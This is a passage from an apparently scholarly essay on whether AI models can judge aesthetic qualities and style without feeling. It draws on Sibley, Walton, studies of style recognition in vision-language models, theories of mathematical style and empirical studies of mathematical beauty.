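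McDowell accepted that an outsider could predict how a community uses a word without sharing its admiration or distaste. He doubted that anyone could do so without even trying to make sense of these attitudes. A language model is better informed than an outsider who makes no such attempt, because it has learned from an enormous amount of writing in which people explain, for example, what they dislike about garish curtains and why a plainer pair would suit the room. Whether the model makes sense of these explanations is disputable.

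The philosophers Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith further objected in 2000 that people learn evaluative words from a limited number of examples and then largely agree about new cases. This agreement would be mysterious if the examples had nothing in common. McDowell's defenders can answer that learners share human reactions, so what garish things have in common is their effect on people.

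A trained network could help to decide between these views. Suppose a network learned from films of dances that audiences had labelled graceful or clumsy, and then sorted new dances about as well as audiences do. Its training labels would have come from people inside the outlook, but it would sort the new dances by the dancers' movements alone, so the movements would have to contain a pattern. A defender of McDowell could reply that if only a calculation with millions of numbers can capture the pattern, it is not a shape that any outsider could see. That may be true, but it is no longer a reason to think that a system without human reactions would fail on new cases.

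### Walton's categories

Kendall Walton's *Categories of Art* (1970) helps explain why the same feature can have opposite effects. Walton imagines a society that has no painting but has an art form called guernicas. Every guernica has the colours and shapes of Picasso's *Guernica*, but the surfaces are moulded differently, some into rolling hills and others into jagged peaks. Picasso's picture would count there as a perfectly flat guernica. In a passage reprinted in Futility Closet's *Modes of Expression* (2020), Walton says that the picture seems violent and dynamic to us but would probably strike these people as "cold, stark, lifeless" or perhaps as restful.

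Walton calls flatness a standard feature of paintings, meaning that it helps make something count as a painting. We take it for granted and attend to the colours and shapes, which are variable features because they differ from one painting to the next. For the other society, the colours and shapes are standard and the surface is variable. A contra-standard feature tends to exclude a work from a category, as a moving part would from the category of paintings. Walton's psychological thesis, as Cavedon-Taylor describes it, is that the aesthetic qualities a work seems to have depend on which of its features are standard, variable or contra-standard.

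Walton also argued that some categories are correct for a work and others are not, depending partly on what the artist intended and which categories the artist's society recognised. *Guernica* is violent, and the other society would be wrong to call it lifeless, because Picasso made it as a painting for people who were used to paintings.

On this account, a speaker needs to know what is usual in a category and which category a work belongs to, and neither seems to require feeling. A network that processes millions of paintings learns what they usually share, and language models have learned a great deal about who made what and when. But knowing these facts is not enough. In *Aesthetic Properties*, a later restatement of the theory, Walton describes aesthetic properties as dependent on context but still perceptual. A viewer has to see *Guernica* as a painting, which takes practice with other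 paintings, and then see the violence in it. A multimodal model gets something like this practice, but the positions disagree, among other things, about whether what it does with the picture counts as perceiving it.

### Whether the lack of rules implies a need for feeling

Photographs of dogs share no arrangement of pixels, and for decades programmers failed to write rules that would pick the dogs out. Networks trained on labelled photographs now do it easily. Such a network follows rules of arithmetic, but nobody can restate them as a list of features that make something a dog. So a system can apply a word to new cases without relying on anything Sibley would call a condition, and hardly anyone thinks picking out dogs requires feeling.

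Sibley says that people apply the word "red" by looking rather than by following rules. Yet a paint shop's colour-matching device can tell red from orange, and presumably has no experience of either. If applying a word takes more than rules, a speaker needs some ability to discern the quality it describes. Sibley means only this ability by "taste", and it would take a further argument to show that a system can discern grace only if it feels something.

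One possible answer from his defenders is that graceful things are much less alike than dogs, which share an anatomy and an ancestry. Kulka, in *Why Aesthetic Value Judgements Cannot Be Justified*, gives the example of three well-balanced paintings: a crowded Venetian scene by Gentile Bellini, a portrait by Alexej von Jawlensky and a still life by Georges Braque. He thinks they have nothing in common except that "well balanced" applies to them.

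Kulka was replying to the philosopher Eddy Zemach, who believed that a snob without taste could avoid being found out. Zemach compared the snob to a colour-blind physicist, who never sees red but can correctly identify red things by measuring wavelengths. The snob cannot see a line as delicate but can learn which physical features go with delicacy. Kulka objects that the comparison assumes what Zemach needed to prove. A law connects wavelengths with colours, but if Sibley is right, no law connects the shapes in a picture with its balance.

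Zemach also thought that an incomplete description of a work usually gives a fair idea of its aesthetic qualities. Kulka imagines an altered *Mona Lisa* to show how badly this can fail. If someone made her cross-eyed and twisted her mouth, the picture would lose its air of mystery, although more than 99% of the canvas would be unchanged.

The altered *Mona Lisa* is a good objection to judging a picture by how much of it matches a masterpiece. It is a much weaker objection to a trained network, because training can make the network's output depend heavily on a few pixels around the mouth, as happens in software that detects smiles. Kulka also accepts that a description complete enough to produce a faithful copy of a picture is enough to determine its aesthetic qualities. Walton would add that one must also know the picture's category. With that addition, the pixels and category together determine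 the qualities, and how much of that relation a system can learn from examples is an empirical question.

Kulka reads Sibley as claiming that non-aesthetic information might not even make an aesthetic description more probable. Sibley's *Aesthetic and Non-Aesthetic* (2001), a follow-up essay in his collected papers, does say that rules cannot support an aesthetic judgement. But Kulka's reading is hard to reconcile with the insensitive man, who is often right. He must have learned something about delicate objects from their lines and colours, and a better learner might be right much more often.

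Another answer is Sibley's view that teaching children aesthetic words would achieve nothing if they lacked certain natural tendencies. Children skip or march to music without being told to, and striking things such as roses and sunsets catch their attention. Adults use these moments to introduce words like "jolly" and "lovely". Sibley's view is plausible about children, but training adjusts a network after every batch of examples, whether or not anything has caught its attention. The tendencies are also partly behaviour. A zombie child would skip to the music too, and its parents could teach it the word "jolly" the same way.

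A defender can also insist that a network which is always right is still guessing. Sibley suggests a test for this when he discusses people who call glassware delicate simply because it is thin. He would not credit them with understanding delicacy unless they could also recognise it in things that no rule covered. A network might pass this test by applying the word correctly to new and varied objects, changing its answer when a small alteration spoiled one of them, and rejecting a false explanation of why a clumsy vase was delicate. It would then be odd to say that it was guessing. If the defender replies that discerning delicacy means consciously seeing it, the need for experience comes from that definition and not from the lack of rules.

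None of this refutes Sibley's remark about the deaf man. A system that found vases neither pleasant nor unpleasant would have no reason of its own to care which were delicate, and a population of such systems would have no use for the word "delicate". That supports the view that the system has borrowed the word from people who do care, but it does not show that the system would misapply it.

### Recognising a style and naming a painter

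Most tests of whether AI systems can classify new works use style names such as "Baroque" rather than words like "graceful". This matters because Kulka argues that Sibley's claim is false of style names. Someone told that a building has pointed arches, ribbed vaults, flying buttresses and long narrow windows can reasonably conclude that it is Gothic. Kulka thinks that rules also govern terms of criticism, such as "boring" and "ugly", and that only terms of praise, such as "beautiful" and "graceful", lack them. A system could therefore recognise every style and still be unable to tell which works were graceful.

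Some of the clearest evidence about recognising styles comes from very simple programs, because they cannot have learned from commentary. Kempfert and Wong's model of Haydn's and Mozart's quartets is one example. The statisticians Frederick Mosteller and David Wallace studied twelve of the *Federalist Papers*, political essays from 1787 and 1788, whose authorship was disputed between Alexander Hamilton and James Madison. Hamilton used the word "upon" about three times per thousand words, and Madison hardly ever used it. Mosteller and Wallace concluded in 1964, from the frequencies of common words like this one, that Madison had very probably written all twelve.

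These programs identify a work's maker by small habits, such as Hamilton's use of "upon", which no reader would say makes his prose vigorous. The art historian Giovanni Morelli used a similar method in the nineteenth century when he attributed paintings by the way the artist drew ears and fingernails. This is a real competence that human experts also use, but it doesn't involve judging what a style is like.

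In 2018, Elgammal and colleagues trained networks on paintings labelled with style names but not dates, and the networks arranged the paintings roughly in the order in which the styles had appeared. This suggests that they had learned gradual changes between styles and not just separate features for each style. Even so, such a network can classify styles well partly by recognising individual painters, since a picture that looks like a Monet is almost certain to be labelled "Impressionism".

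Multimodal models raise a further difficulty, because they may know a lot about a famous painter from text. A model that recognises *The Starry Night* can say that Van Gogh's brushstrokes are restless without using the brushstrokes in front of it. *VLMs Need Words* (Shahgir, Chen and colleagues, 2026) separated naming from visual comparison. In one task, a model was shown a painting and had to choose which of four others had the same style. Its results for painters it could name were compared with its results for painters it could not. Other tasks used the same design with points on photographed objects, faces and simple shapes. A point on a bicycle might be the pedal, which has a familiar name, or a joint in the frame that most people have no word for. The unfamiliar shapes were random squiggles.

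The table gives the results for one model, Qwen3VL-8B, when it reasoned in words before answering. Guessing would be right 25% of the time.

| What the model had to match | Correct when it had a name | Correct when it had no name |
|---|---|---|
| Paintings in the same style | 73.0% | 37.2% |
| Points on objects | 65.3% | 47.9% |
| Faces | 85.2% | 63.8% |
| Shapes | 99.9% | 37.7% |

The model did only a little better than guessing when it could not name the painter. Shahgir and colleagues think models of this kind turn pictures into words and then compare the words. This works well for a star or a celebrity, but for a squiggle the model invents a vague description that can mislead it. It matched 57.1% of the squiggles when it had to answer without first reasoning in words, compared with 37.7% when it reasoned first.

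The model still held the visual information. When the researchers directly compared its internal activity for the different squiggles, the closest match was the right one 86.1% of the time. Training the models on made-up names for the squiggles improved their answers. Training them further on the matching task itself improved their answers more, and seemed to make them compare the images without going through words. The weakness therefore comes from the usual training, and developers can change it.

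The result for paintings is harder to interpret than the result for squiggles. The painters a model can name are usually famous, so it has probably processed more of their pictures as well as more writing about them. Their styles may also be more distinctive. Qwen3VL-8B is a small model by 2026 standards, and larger ones might do better.

Ghildyal and colleagues found a similar drop when they tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on Wölfflin's terms. It answered perfectly about popular paintings but scored not far above chance on some computer-generated ones. Software for detecting AI-made art has a related problem. In *Robustness of AI-Art Detectors under Generator Shift*, Thakur, Li and Stamp (2026) trained five detectors on pictures from older image generators. The detectors worked well on similar pictures but mistook many from a newer generator for human work. Detecting whether AI made a picture is a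 different task from recognising its style, but Sibley expected this kind of failure from a person who relies on past cases.

Given these findings, a model should be credited with recognising a style only if it can do so in works by makers it cannot name. The Haydn and Mozart model shows that some systems can. But a fluent account of a famous painter's style is not evidence that a model can do this.

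### Style features inside models

Elgammal and colleagues warned that a network typically relies on visual features that people cannot interpret. Researchers have since found ways to identify some of these features. *Does AI See like Art Historians?* (Limpijankit, Alshomary et al., 2026), a collaboration between computer scientists and art historians, tested multimodal models on sorting pictures into closely related styles. One set had 2,500 paintings and prints, divided equally among Baroque, Northern Renaissance, Realism, Rococo and Romanticism. A similar set covered modern art, and a smaller one covered architecture.

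The researchers cut each picture into sixteen patches and recorded a model's internal activity as it began to name a style. They used a statistical method to break this activity into recurring components. To find out what a component responded to, they collected the patches that activated it most. One component responded to dense crosshatching in black-and-white engravings, and another to distressed figures tangled with monsters.

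A simple classifier using only the components could predict, with up to 95% accuracy, which style the model would name for a patch. This figure measures how well the components account for the model's answers, not how often those answers were right. To test whether the components influenced the answers, the researchers blurred the four patches in each picture that were most typical of its style. The model was then less confident of the correct style than when they blurred four random patches, and the difference was statistically significant in almost every case.

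Six art historians then examined the components. They judged that most components represented something coherent, and that most of those the model linked with a given picture were relevant to the picture and its style. When they disagreed with the model, it was often because one component covered very varied images. The model also tended to classify Realist works as Romantic, but the art historians thought the two styles overlapped and some of the official labels were debatable.

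So a model can name a style for roughly the reasons an expert would give. But monsters are part of a picture's subject, not of how the artist made it, so the model is partly recognising what Northern Renaissance artists liked to depict. Art historians also use subjects as clues, but someone who asks about style usually wants to know about more than that. Also, anyone with normal eyesight can point out crosshatching. Such features are enough to identify a Northern Renaissance engraving, but by Sibley's argument they would not be enough to justify calling it graceful.

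There is less evidence of this kind about music. In the 2026 position paper *Machine Neuroaesthetics Is Advancing Computational Creativity*, Hu surveys studies that found features for genre, timbre and instrument inside music models, and for brushwork, texture and palette inside CLIP. Hu suggests that developers could use such features to assess new works, and states that the proposal concerns what models compute and does not imply that they feel anything. A feature for timbre could help a model tell an oboe from a clarinet, but judging whether the oboe's entry was graceful would require much more.

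A more direct test of Sibley's argument would use new drawings of vases that people call graceful. An experimenter could alter the curve of each vase in tiny steps until most people stopped calling it graceful, and see whether a model stopped at about the same point. Because the drawings would be new and have no famous maker, the model could not rely on what critics had written. Close agreement with people's judgements across many different shapes would cast serious doubt on Sibley's claim that small changes would defeat a learner without taste. If the model kept saying "graceful" well after people had stopped, it would resemble his insensitive man.

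### Three styles of philosophical writing

Style in prose can be more abstract than crosshatching or frequent use of "upon". *Human and AI Perspectives on Academic Aesthetics* (Iannilli and Naukkarinen, 2025) divides writing about aesthetics into three styles. Verb-driven writing focuses on activities such as making and looking, and the paper's model for it is John Dewey. Noun-driven writing focuses on objects and how to classify them, as Arthur Danto does when he asks what makes something an artwork. Adjective-driven writing focuses on qualities, and the paper's example is Sibley.

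Iannilli and Naukkarinen taught the scheme to students and asked them to look for the three styles in texts by these philosophers. The students had to consider how each philosopher thought and argued, not just count verbs, nouns and adjectives. They learned to use the scheme fairly easily, and although they classified one philosopher differently from their teachers, they gave good reasons. Iannilli and Naukkarinen also tried the scheme informally on several AI systems, which gave more or less acceptable answers after a few attempts.

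They do not treat this as a successful test, and report no scores for the students or the systems. They say that anyone who has learned the scheme soon starts to find examples of it everywhere, and that an AI system told what to look for will find them even more readily, which they call a "self-fulfilling prophecy". Most of their work with AI is still to come. So far, students have been recording their analyses in tables that a language model can use.

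In any case, the trial could not have shown much about recognising style. Dewey, Danto and Sibley are famous, and a language model is trained on many accounts of how they differ, so it could classify their texts correctly without examining them. A better test would use unattributed passages by little-known authors and compare the model's classifications with those of readers who had worked independently of one another. It would also include passages that fit none of the three styles, to check whether the model could identify them as such.

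## Style in mathematics, where there is little to see or hear

Mathematicians wrote about style before the word was common in discussions of painting. Bonaventura Cavalieri remarked in 1635 that he could recast his theorems in the "Archimedean style". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy dates the general use of the word for painting to the 1660s.

A proof has hardly any look or sound of its own, so proofs differ in style mostly in how their authors reason and explain. This makes mathematics useful for asking whether a claim about style describes the work or people's response to it. The claim that Haydn's quartets are wittier than Mozart's may be partly about what amuses listeners, but whether one mathematician uses more inequalities than another doesn't depend on anyone's response.

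### From epsilons to axioms

In a 1935 article summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the French mathematician Claude Chevalley described how one style of mathematics replaced another. He named the older style after the Greek letter ε (epsilon), which Karl Weierstrass used to define a limit. Mathematicians before Weierstrass had spoken loosely of "infinitely small" quantities. On his definition, f(x) approaches the limit L as x approaches a if, for every positive number ε, there is a positive number δ such that f(x) is within ε of L whenever x is within δ of a but not equal to it.

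Mathematicians needed this precision because Weierstrass had found a continuous function that has no slope at any point. Its existence meant that many accepted proofs had relied on assumptions nobody had justified.

According to Chevalley, the epsilon style is visible on the page. Its users write ε everywhere, often with subscripts, and prove inequalities where their predecessors proved equations. He thought the inequalities also explained why mathematicians moved on from the style. An inequality makes sense only for things that have an order, which in practice meant the real numbers, so users of the style had to construct everything else from real numbers. Group theory and other new branches of algebra dealt with relationships that nobody could construct this way.

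The axiomatic style that followed extended Hilbert's method of implicit definition from geometry to other branches of mathematics. It is recognizable by a list of axioms near the beginning, theorems that assume only what their proofs need, and a reluctance to borrow methods from other branches.

The difference shows in proofs that the sum of two continuous functions, f and g, is continuous. Roughly, a function is continuous if a small enough change in x makes only a small change in its value. A writer in the epsilon style takes any ε, finds a δ such that changing x by less than δ changes f and g by less than ε/2 each, and concludes that their sum changes by less than ε. A writer in the axiomatic style points out that addition is continuous, and that performing one continuous operation after another gives a continuous result. This proof contains no inequalities, and it works for any objects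 whose addition is continuous, not only numbers.

A program could tell the two proofs apart by counting inequality signs, much as Mosteller and Wallace recognised Hamilton by his use of "upon". But Hamilton could have avoided "upon" without changing his arguments, whereas the epsilon proof depends on its inequalities. Marquis, in *The Structuralist Mathematical Style*, quotes the philosopher David Rabouin's view that Henri Poincaré adopted the epsilon style because it allowed powerful new inferences, not because he shared Weierstrass's conception of the objects involved.

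Marquis proposes that mathematicians have a style when they define and infer things in systematic ways that differ significantly from what is standard in their community. Recognising a mathematical style therefore requires knowing the standard. Every modern analysis textbook uses ε, for example, so readers can no longer learn much about an author from the letter. A system could learn such standards by processing enough other texts, as it could the features Walton considers standard for a category of art.

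### Three ways to introduce the complex numbers

The philosopher Gilles-Gaston Granger gave the most detailed theory of mathematical style in *Essai d'une philosophie du style* (1968). De Donato (2025) explains in *Stile e scrittura della matematica secondo Gilles-Gaston Granger* that Granger treated style as a relation between form and content, not just a way of expressing something. Granger's preface uses the example of complex numbers, which have the form a + bi, where i² = −1. In ordinary algebra, multiplying 1 + i by 2i gives 2i + 2i², or −2 + 2i. Granger describes three ways to introduce these numbers, and each gives the same answer.

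A teacher can introduce complex numbers as arrows, each with a length and an angle. The number 1 + i is an arrow of length √2 at 45 degrees to the horizontal, and 2i is an arrow of length 2 pointing straight up. Trigonometry turns them into the pairs (1, 1) and (0, 2), which say how far each arrow goes across and up. Addition is now obvious, since the pairs add up to (1, 3). Multiplication is done by multiplying the lengths and adding the angles, which gives an arrow of length 2√2 at 135 degrees, or the pair (−2, 2). This rule is correct, but nothing about arrows suggests that they should be multiplied this way.

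A teacher can also introduce complex numbers as operators, which are instructions for changing arrows. Then 2i means "turn the arrow 90 degrees anticlockwise and double its length", and 1 + i means "turn it 45 degrees anticlockwise and stretch it by √2". Multiplying two numbers means following one instruction and then the other, so the product of these two turns an arrow 135 degrees and stretches it by 2√2, which takes (1, 0) to (−2, 2). This makes the multiplication rule obvious, along with i² = −1, because two quarter-turns reverse an arrow. Addition is harder to understand. You have to apply each instruction to the same arrow and add the results, and it is not immediately clear that a single turn and stretch would always have the same effect.

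In the third approach, complex numbers are square matrices, which are grids of ordinary numbers. The number a + bi is the grid with rows (a, −b) and (b, a), so 1 + i has rows (1, −1) and (1, 1), and 2i has rows (0, −2) and (2, 0). To multiply two matrices, you combine each row of one with each column of the other:

| Entry of the product | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Top left | 1 × 0 + (−1) × 2 | −2 |
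| Top right | 1 × (−2) + (−1) × 0 | −2 |
| Bottom left | 1 × 0 + 1 × 2 | 2 |
| Bottom right | 1 × (−2) + 1 × 0 | −2 |

The product is the matrix with rows (−2, −2) and (2, −2), which represents −2 + 2i. Matrices make it harder to picture what the multiplication does, but they make it clear that complex numbers involve nothing mysterious, because every entry is a real number. You can also write x for the matrix that represents i and calculate with polynomials, replacing x² with −1. Then (1 + x) × 2x = 2x + 2x² = 2x − 2.

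Granger argues that the numbers are the same in all three cases, but each approach directs attention to different uses and extensions. Someone who thinks of complex numbers as operators may ask what would turn and stretch arrows in three dimensions, a question that leads to the quaternions William Rowan Hamilton discovered in 1843. Someone who thinks of them as polynomials may replace the rule x² = −1 with x² = 2 and get numbers that involve √2.

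One can judge how obvious a result is by counting the steps from a definition to the result, or by measuring how quickly students find it, even though "obvious" may sound like the name of a feeling. The number of steps depends on what the reader already knows, and there is no reason to think it depends on whether the reader enjoys mathematics. A system that felt nothing could therefore say correctly that the operator approach makes multiplication easier to understand.

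### Whether style is only colouring

Frege observed that "Unfortunately, it's snowing" is true in exactly the same circumstances as "It's snowing". He called additions like "unfortunately" colouring, which may tell us about the speaker's state of mind but does not affect whether the sentence is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes three answers to the question of whether mathematical style is more than colouring.

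One view is that style is only colouring, so two proofs that differ in style can have exactly the same content. Granger held that style affects how people grasp a mathematical structure and what they can do with it, though the structure often stays the same. The philosopher Ian Hacking went further and held that a new style of reasoning introduces new objects, new kinds of evidence and new sentences that can be true or false. He thought those sentences had nothing to be right or wrong about before the style existed. Granger's theory is compatible with the belief that numbers exist independently of mathematicians, but Hacking's is not.

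A change of style can lose something, which is hard to explain if style is only colouring. The historian Jeremy Gray describes a case in Mathematisches Forschungsinstitut Oberwolfach's *Disciplines and Styles in Pure Mathematics, 1800-2000* (2010), a collection of workshop talks. In 1857 Bernhard Riemann published a theory about functions on abstract surfaces. Other mathematicians found the surfaces hard to visualise, and several good ones rewrote the theory in terms of curves in a plane. Their version left out the theory's topology, the part about features of a surface that survive stretching and bending. Two of Riemann's students were appalled. Gray suspects it is probably impossible to say the same thing in two styles.

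This case does not decide between Granger and Hacking, because Granger accepts that some changes of style also change the concepts. None of the three answers implies that a speaker must feel something to discuss style competently. If style is colouring, the speaker has to notice words like "unfortunately". If Granger is right, the speaker has to follow the mathematics. If Hacking is right, the speaker also has to know what counts as evidence in each style.

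### What the texts can settle

Riemann and Weierstrass, who both studied functions of complex numbers, are a standard example of contrasting styles in mathematics. In another of the workshop talks published by Mathematisches Forschungsinstitut Oberwolfach, Umberto Bottazzini explains that Weierstrass wanted to build the theory on "algebraic truths". He started from power series, which are infinite sums such as 1 + x + x² + x³ + …. Riemann used surfaces with several layers and proved that functions with certain properties existed on them without first giving formulas for the functions. Weierstrass said that Riemann's results agreed completely with his own, although their foundations were quite different.

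Dedekind and Kronecker differed in a similar way over algebraic numbers, the solutions of polynomial equations with whole-number coefficients. Kronecker wanted every concept and proof to come with a finite procedure for carrying it out. In an 1876 letter, Dedekind said he wanted to rely on simple basic concepts rather than particular expressions, and compared this with Riemann's work on functions. Hilbert later turned the comparison into a principle, which he attributed to Riemann, that proofs should use concepts alone and not computation.

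Harold Edwards, a mathematician and historian, checked this description against Riemann's own work. He found that Riemann was a master of computation and used formulas as tools, for example in his work on the zeta function, the subject of the Riemann hypothesis. Edwards wanted to revive Kronecker's approach, so he was not neutral, but anyone can look up the passages he cites. One of his examples is a formula that Carl Siegel published in 1932 from Riemann's unpublished notes. Hilbert, writing in 1897, could rely only on the published papers, which were more polished.

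Claims about these four mathematicians vary in how far the texts can settle them.

| Claim | Whether the texts are enough to check it |
|---|---|
| Weierstrass relied on power series and avoided a central theorem of Augustin-Louis Cauchy's about integrals | Yes, by looking at what his proofs use |
| Kronecker gave finite procedures more often than Dedekind | Yes, by checking whether each proof that something exists also says how to find it |
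| Riemann avoided computation | Yes, and Edwards's examples count against it |
| Dedekind explained his ideas more clearly than Kronecker | Only partly, because clarity depends on how well readers understand |
| Kronecker's approach is more beautiful than Dedekind's | Not unless people first agree on what makes mathematics beautiful |

Metaphors are sometimes easier to check than they seem. Alexander Grothendieck, one of the leading mathematicians of the twentieth century, compared his way of working to a rising sea. He would develop general theory around a problem until the problem was under water. A reader could test this description by looking for long stretches of general theory before the main theorem, followed by a short proof.

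### Bieberbach's racial theory of style

Ludwig Bieberbach was a prominent German mathematician and a Nazi. In 1934 he defended the students who had forced Edmund Landau, a Jewish mathematician, out of teaching at Göttingen. He claimed that race determined mathematical style and that Landau's style was foreign to the German spirit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes his comparison of Landau with another German mathematician, Erhard Schmidt. Bieberbach called Schmidt's work "concrete, intuitive" and its construction "organic", but called Landau's style "foreign to reality, antagonistic to life, inorganic".

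This reads like fluent criticism, but Bieberbach had no good evidence for the theory behind it. He wrote that for a National Socialist the influence of race on style "requires of course no proof at all". His theory held that German mathematicians worked from intuition while Jewish and French ones preferred formal manipulation, so he had to explain away important figures such as Weierstrass and Hilbert. Two decades earlier, during the First World War, the French physicist Pierre Duhem had said almost the opposite, that the Germans were good at slow, strict deduction but lacked the intuitive subtlety of the French.

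Some of the features Bieberbach picked out were real. In another of the workshop talks published by Mathematisches Forschungsinstitut Oberwolfach, Norbert Schappacher mentions that Bieberbach objected to how Landau defined π in a textbook. Landau used the cosine function, which he had introduced through a power series, instead of the circumference of a circle, as anyone can check in the book. But Weierstrass also built his work on power series, so the definition is no evidence of a racial difference.

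Moritz Epple suggests that Chevalley's 1935 article was partly a response to Bieberbach, although it never mentions him. The article describes styles that mathematicians take up and abandon as their problems change, which is incompatible with the idea that a person's race determines their style.

Bieberbach was an accomplished mathematician and presumably took pleasure in mathematics, but he still generalised badly. He could have tested his theory by removing the names from some papers and asking people to sort them by his criteria. A language model could produce equally confident nonsense about national or racial styles, since its training data contains plenty of it, and the same test would expose the model's mistakes.

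### Beauty, enlightenment and discovery

Poincaré gave the best-known argument that mathematicians need feeling. In *Science and Method* (1908), he suggested that the unconscious mind produces many combinations of ideas, nearly all useless, and that only those that appeal to the mathematician's sense of beauty reach consciousness. He concluded that a person without this sense could never be a real discoverer.

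Discovery requires selecting promising ideas, because nobody could try every combination. Since Poincaré's time, AI systems have found proofs that mathematicians had sought for decades without success. Either these systems have the feeling Poincaré described, or ideas can be selected without it. A network can learn to score possible next steps by how often similar steps led to a proof, and the scores could guide the search whether or not the network felt anything. Poincaré may still have been right about how human mathematicians select ideas.

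According to Inglis and Aberdein's *Beauty Is Not Simplicity* (2014), the mathematician and philosopher Gian-Carlo Rota thought that mathematicians who call a proof beautiful really mean that it is enlightening. Understanding a proof usually takes long and painful work, but people later remember it as though a light bulb had suddenly come on. Rota thought mathematicians talk about beauty to avoid the messier subject of enlightenment. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) quotes his remark that a theorem may seem beautiful in one context and trivial in another.

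If Rota is right, a system could judge a proof's beauty by working out how much it would help people understand. Researchers could test that judgement by checking whether people who read the proof can then solve related problems. The system would still be judging how people respond, but the response would be a gain in ability and need not be a pleasure.

In *When a proof feels beautiful (Even if you don't completely understand it)*, Inglis (2026) asks whether people must fully understand a proof to appreciate its beauty. In one experiment, people who said they understood a proof better also tended to rate its aesthetic qualities more highly, but those aesthetic ratings had almost no relation to how well they did on two tests of understanding. Finding a proof beautiful may therefore be more closely connected with feeling that one understands it than with understanding it. A system that predicted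 only what readers would learn from a proof might be wrong about which proofs they would find beautiful.

### Studies of mathematical beauty

In *The experience of mathematical beauty and its neural correlates* (2014), Zeki, Romaya and colleagues looked for signs of feeling in the brain. They asked 15 postgraduate and postdoctoral mathematicians to rate 60 formulas from −5 (ugly) to +5 (beautiful). About two weeks later, the mathematicians rated the formulas again as ugly, neutral or beautiful while in a brain scanner. Afterwards they reported how well they understood each one.

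The mathematicians' favourite formula was Leonhard Euler's identity, 1 + e^(iπ) = 0, and the one they most consistently called ugly was an infinite series for 1/π by Srinivasa Ramanujan. Activity in part of the medial orbitofrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, was higher for formulas they found more beautiful, even after the researchers allowed for differences in understanding. Earlier studies had connected the same region with beauty in pictures and music. All 14 mathematicians who answered a later questionnaire said that beautiful equations gave them pleasure or satisfaction.

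Mathematicians gave 333 ratings to the formulas they said they understood best: 205 "beautiful", 97 "neutral" and 31 "ugly". Understanding a formula therefore does not guarantee finding it beautiful. The researchers also showed the formulas to 12 people without mathematical training, who said they did not understand them at all in about 90% of cases. These people sometimes rated formulas positively anyway, perhaps because they liked how the symbols looked.

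The study is good evidence that mathematicians' judgements of beauty go along with pleasure, but it does not show that the pleasure produces the judgements. The same general brain region also responds to other rewards. The correlation between the mathematicians' ratings before the scan and their ratings during it, a few weeks later, was 0.61. Since their own opinions changed this much, nobody should expect a machine to predict them perfectly.

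Inglis and Aberdein asked 255 mathematicians, more than half of them PhD students, to think of a proof they had recently read or refereed. Each then rated how accurately 80 adjectives described that proof. Inglis and Aberdein used a statistical method to group adjectives whose ratings tended to rise and fall together. They found that the descriptions varied in four main ways, which they called aesthetics, intricacy, utility and precision.

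Many mathematicians have said that beautiful proofs are simple ones, but the ratings did not support this.

| Adjective | Correlation with "beautiful" |
|---|---|
| Elegant | 0.75 |
| Pleasing | 0.68 |
| Enlightening | 0.57 |
| Definitive | 0.26 |
| Simple | 0.08 |
| Ugly | −0.48 |

The figure for "enlightening" gives Rota some support, though "beautiful" was slightly more closely related to "pleasing". Inglis and Aberdein suggest that people associate beauty with simplicity because simple proofs are easier to remember and so come to mind first when someone asks for a beautiful one. If so, a language model might repeat this mistake if it learned about beauty from mathematicians' essays, but might avoid it if it learned from their comments on particular proofs.

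The participants described different proofs, so the study doesn't show whether they would have agreed about the same one. Other evidence suggests they might not have. Sa and colleagues (2024) note that philosophers who treat mathematical beauty as objective usually expect experts to agree, but that several studies have found widespread disagreement. They add that mathematicians may have different standards for calling something beautiful and still agree about which of two things is more beautiful. Inglis and Aberdein's *Are aesthetic judgements purely aesthetic?* reports an experiment in which mathematicians' opinions of a proof's aesthetic qualities tended to shift towards the opinions of others. Even people who feel the beauty of a proof may therefore base part of their judgement on what others think.

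Samuel Johnson and Stefan Steinerberger (2019) asked whether people without professional training in mathematics share a sense of what proofs are like. One group matched four mathematical arguments with four landscape paintings by how similar they seemed, and another group did the same with piano pieces. People agreed more than they would have by chance. According to Neuroscience News' *We like our math like we like our art*, a third group rated the arguments and paintings for beauty and for nine other qualities adapted from an essay by the mathematician G. H. Hardy, such as profundity, clarity and intricacy.

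For both arguments and paintings, a high rating for elegance best predicted a high rating for beauty. This does not explain much, because "elegant" and "beautiful" mean nearly the same thing to many people. More interestingly, Scientific American reports that the third group's ratings could predict which paintings the first group had matched with which arguments. The prediction only required comparing lists of numbers, so a program could make it without feeling anything. But the numbers came from people's responses, and four arguments are too few to tell whether the method would work for mathematics in general.

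### Machine-found proofs

AI systems often write proofs in a formal language so that a computer can check every step. *A New Style of Proof for Mathematics Organized as a Network of Axiomatic Theories* (2018) compares formal proofs with traditional ones, which mix symbols with ordinary prose. It rates formal proofs low for beauty, because their strict rules leave authors less freedom, and rates traditional proofs low for discovery by machine. It also reports that some mathematicians will not accept a theorem until somebody finds an elegant proof.

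These ratings are one paper's assessment, and they concern a proof's format more than its author. A person's formal proof can be as tedious to read as a machine's, and an AI system can also write a proof in ordinary prose. So if mathematicians find a machine's formal proof ugly, that is weak evidence about whether the machine has any sense of style. A fairer comparison would use prose proofs of the same theorems by people and by AI systems. Mathematicians who did not know who or what wrote each proof could rate them on Inglis and Aberdein's adjectives, and the systems could try to predict the ratings.

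## What conscious feeling could add to talk about art

Even if a system discussed proofs, quartets and paintings as well as the best human critics, people would still ask whether it felt anything. Philosophers of mind have long argued about what difference the answer would make. They mostly rely on imagined cases, because nobody can remove a real critic's experience without changing anything else about her.

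### The zombie critic

A music critic's philosophical zombie would be an exact physical copy of her that feels nothing. When the critic writes that a slow movement by Mozart is consoling, the zombie would write the same sentence, because the same things would happen in its brain. It would also prefer the same performances and notice the same weak passage in a new work. Its reviews would match hers word for word, so they could not be less discerning.

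If zombies are possible, discerning talk about art does not logically require experience. But a zombie critic writes good reviews only because the thought experiment stipulates it. In *The Conscious Mind*, the philosopher David Chalmers describes his own zombie twin, who professes to love deep greens and purples, and calls this twin "only a logical possibility, not an empirical one". He believes that laws of nature connect certain physical processes with experience, so in his view a perfect physical copy of a critic would be conscious if someone actually built one.

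The zombie example therefore cannot show whether engineers could build an unfeeling system that talks like a critic. It shows even less about language models, which are not copies of anyone's brain and so might not say what a critic would say. Many philosophers also deny that zombies are possible. Jackson (1982), in *Epiphenomenal Qualia*, concedes that the idea rests on an intuition that some people sincerely do not share.

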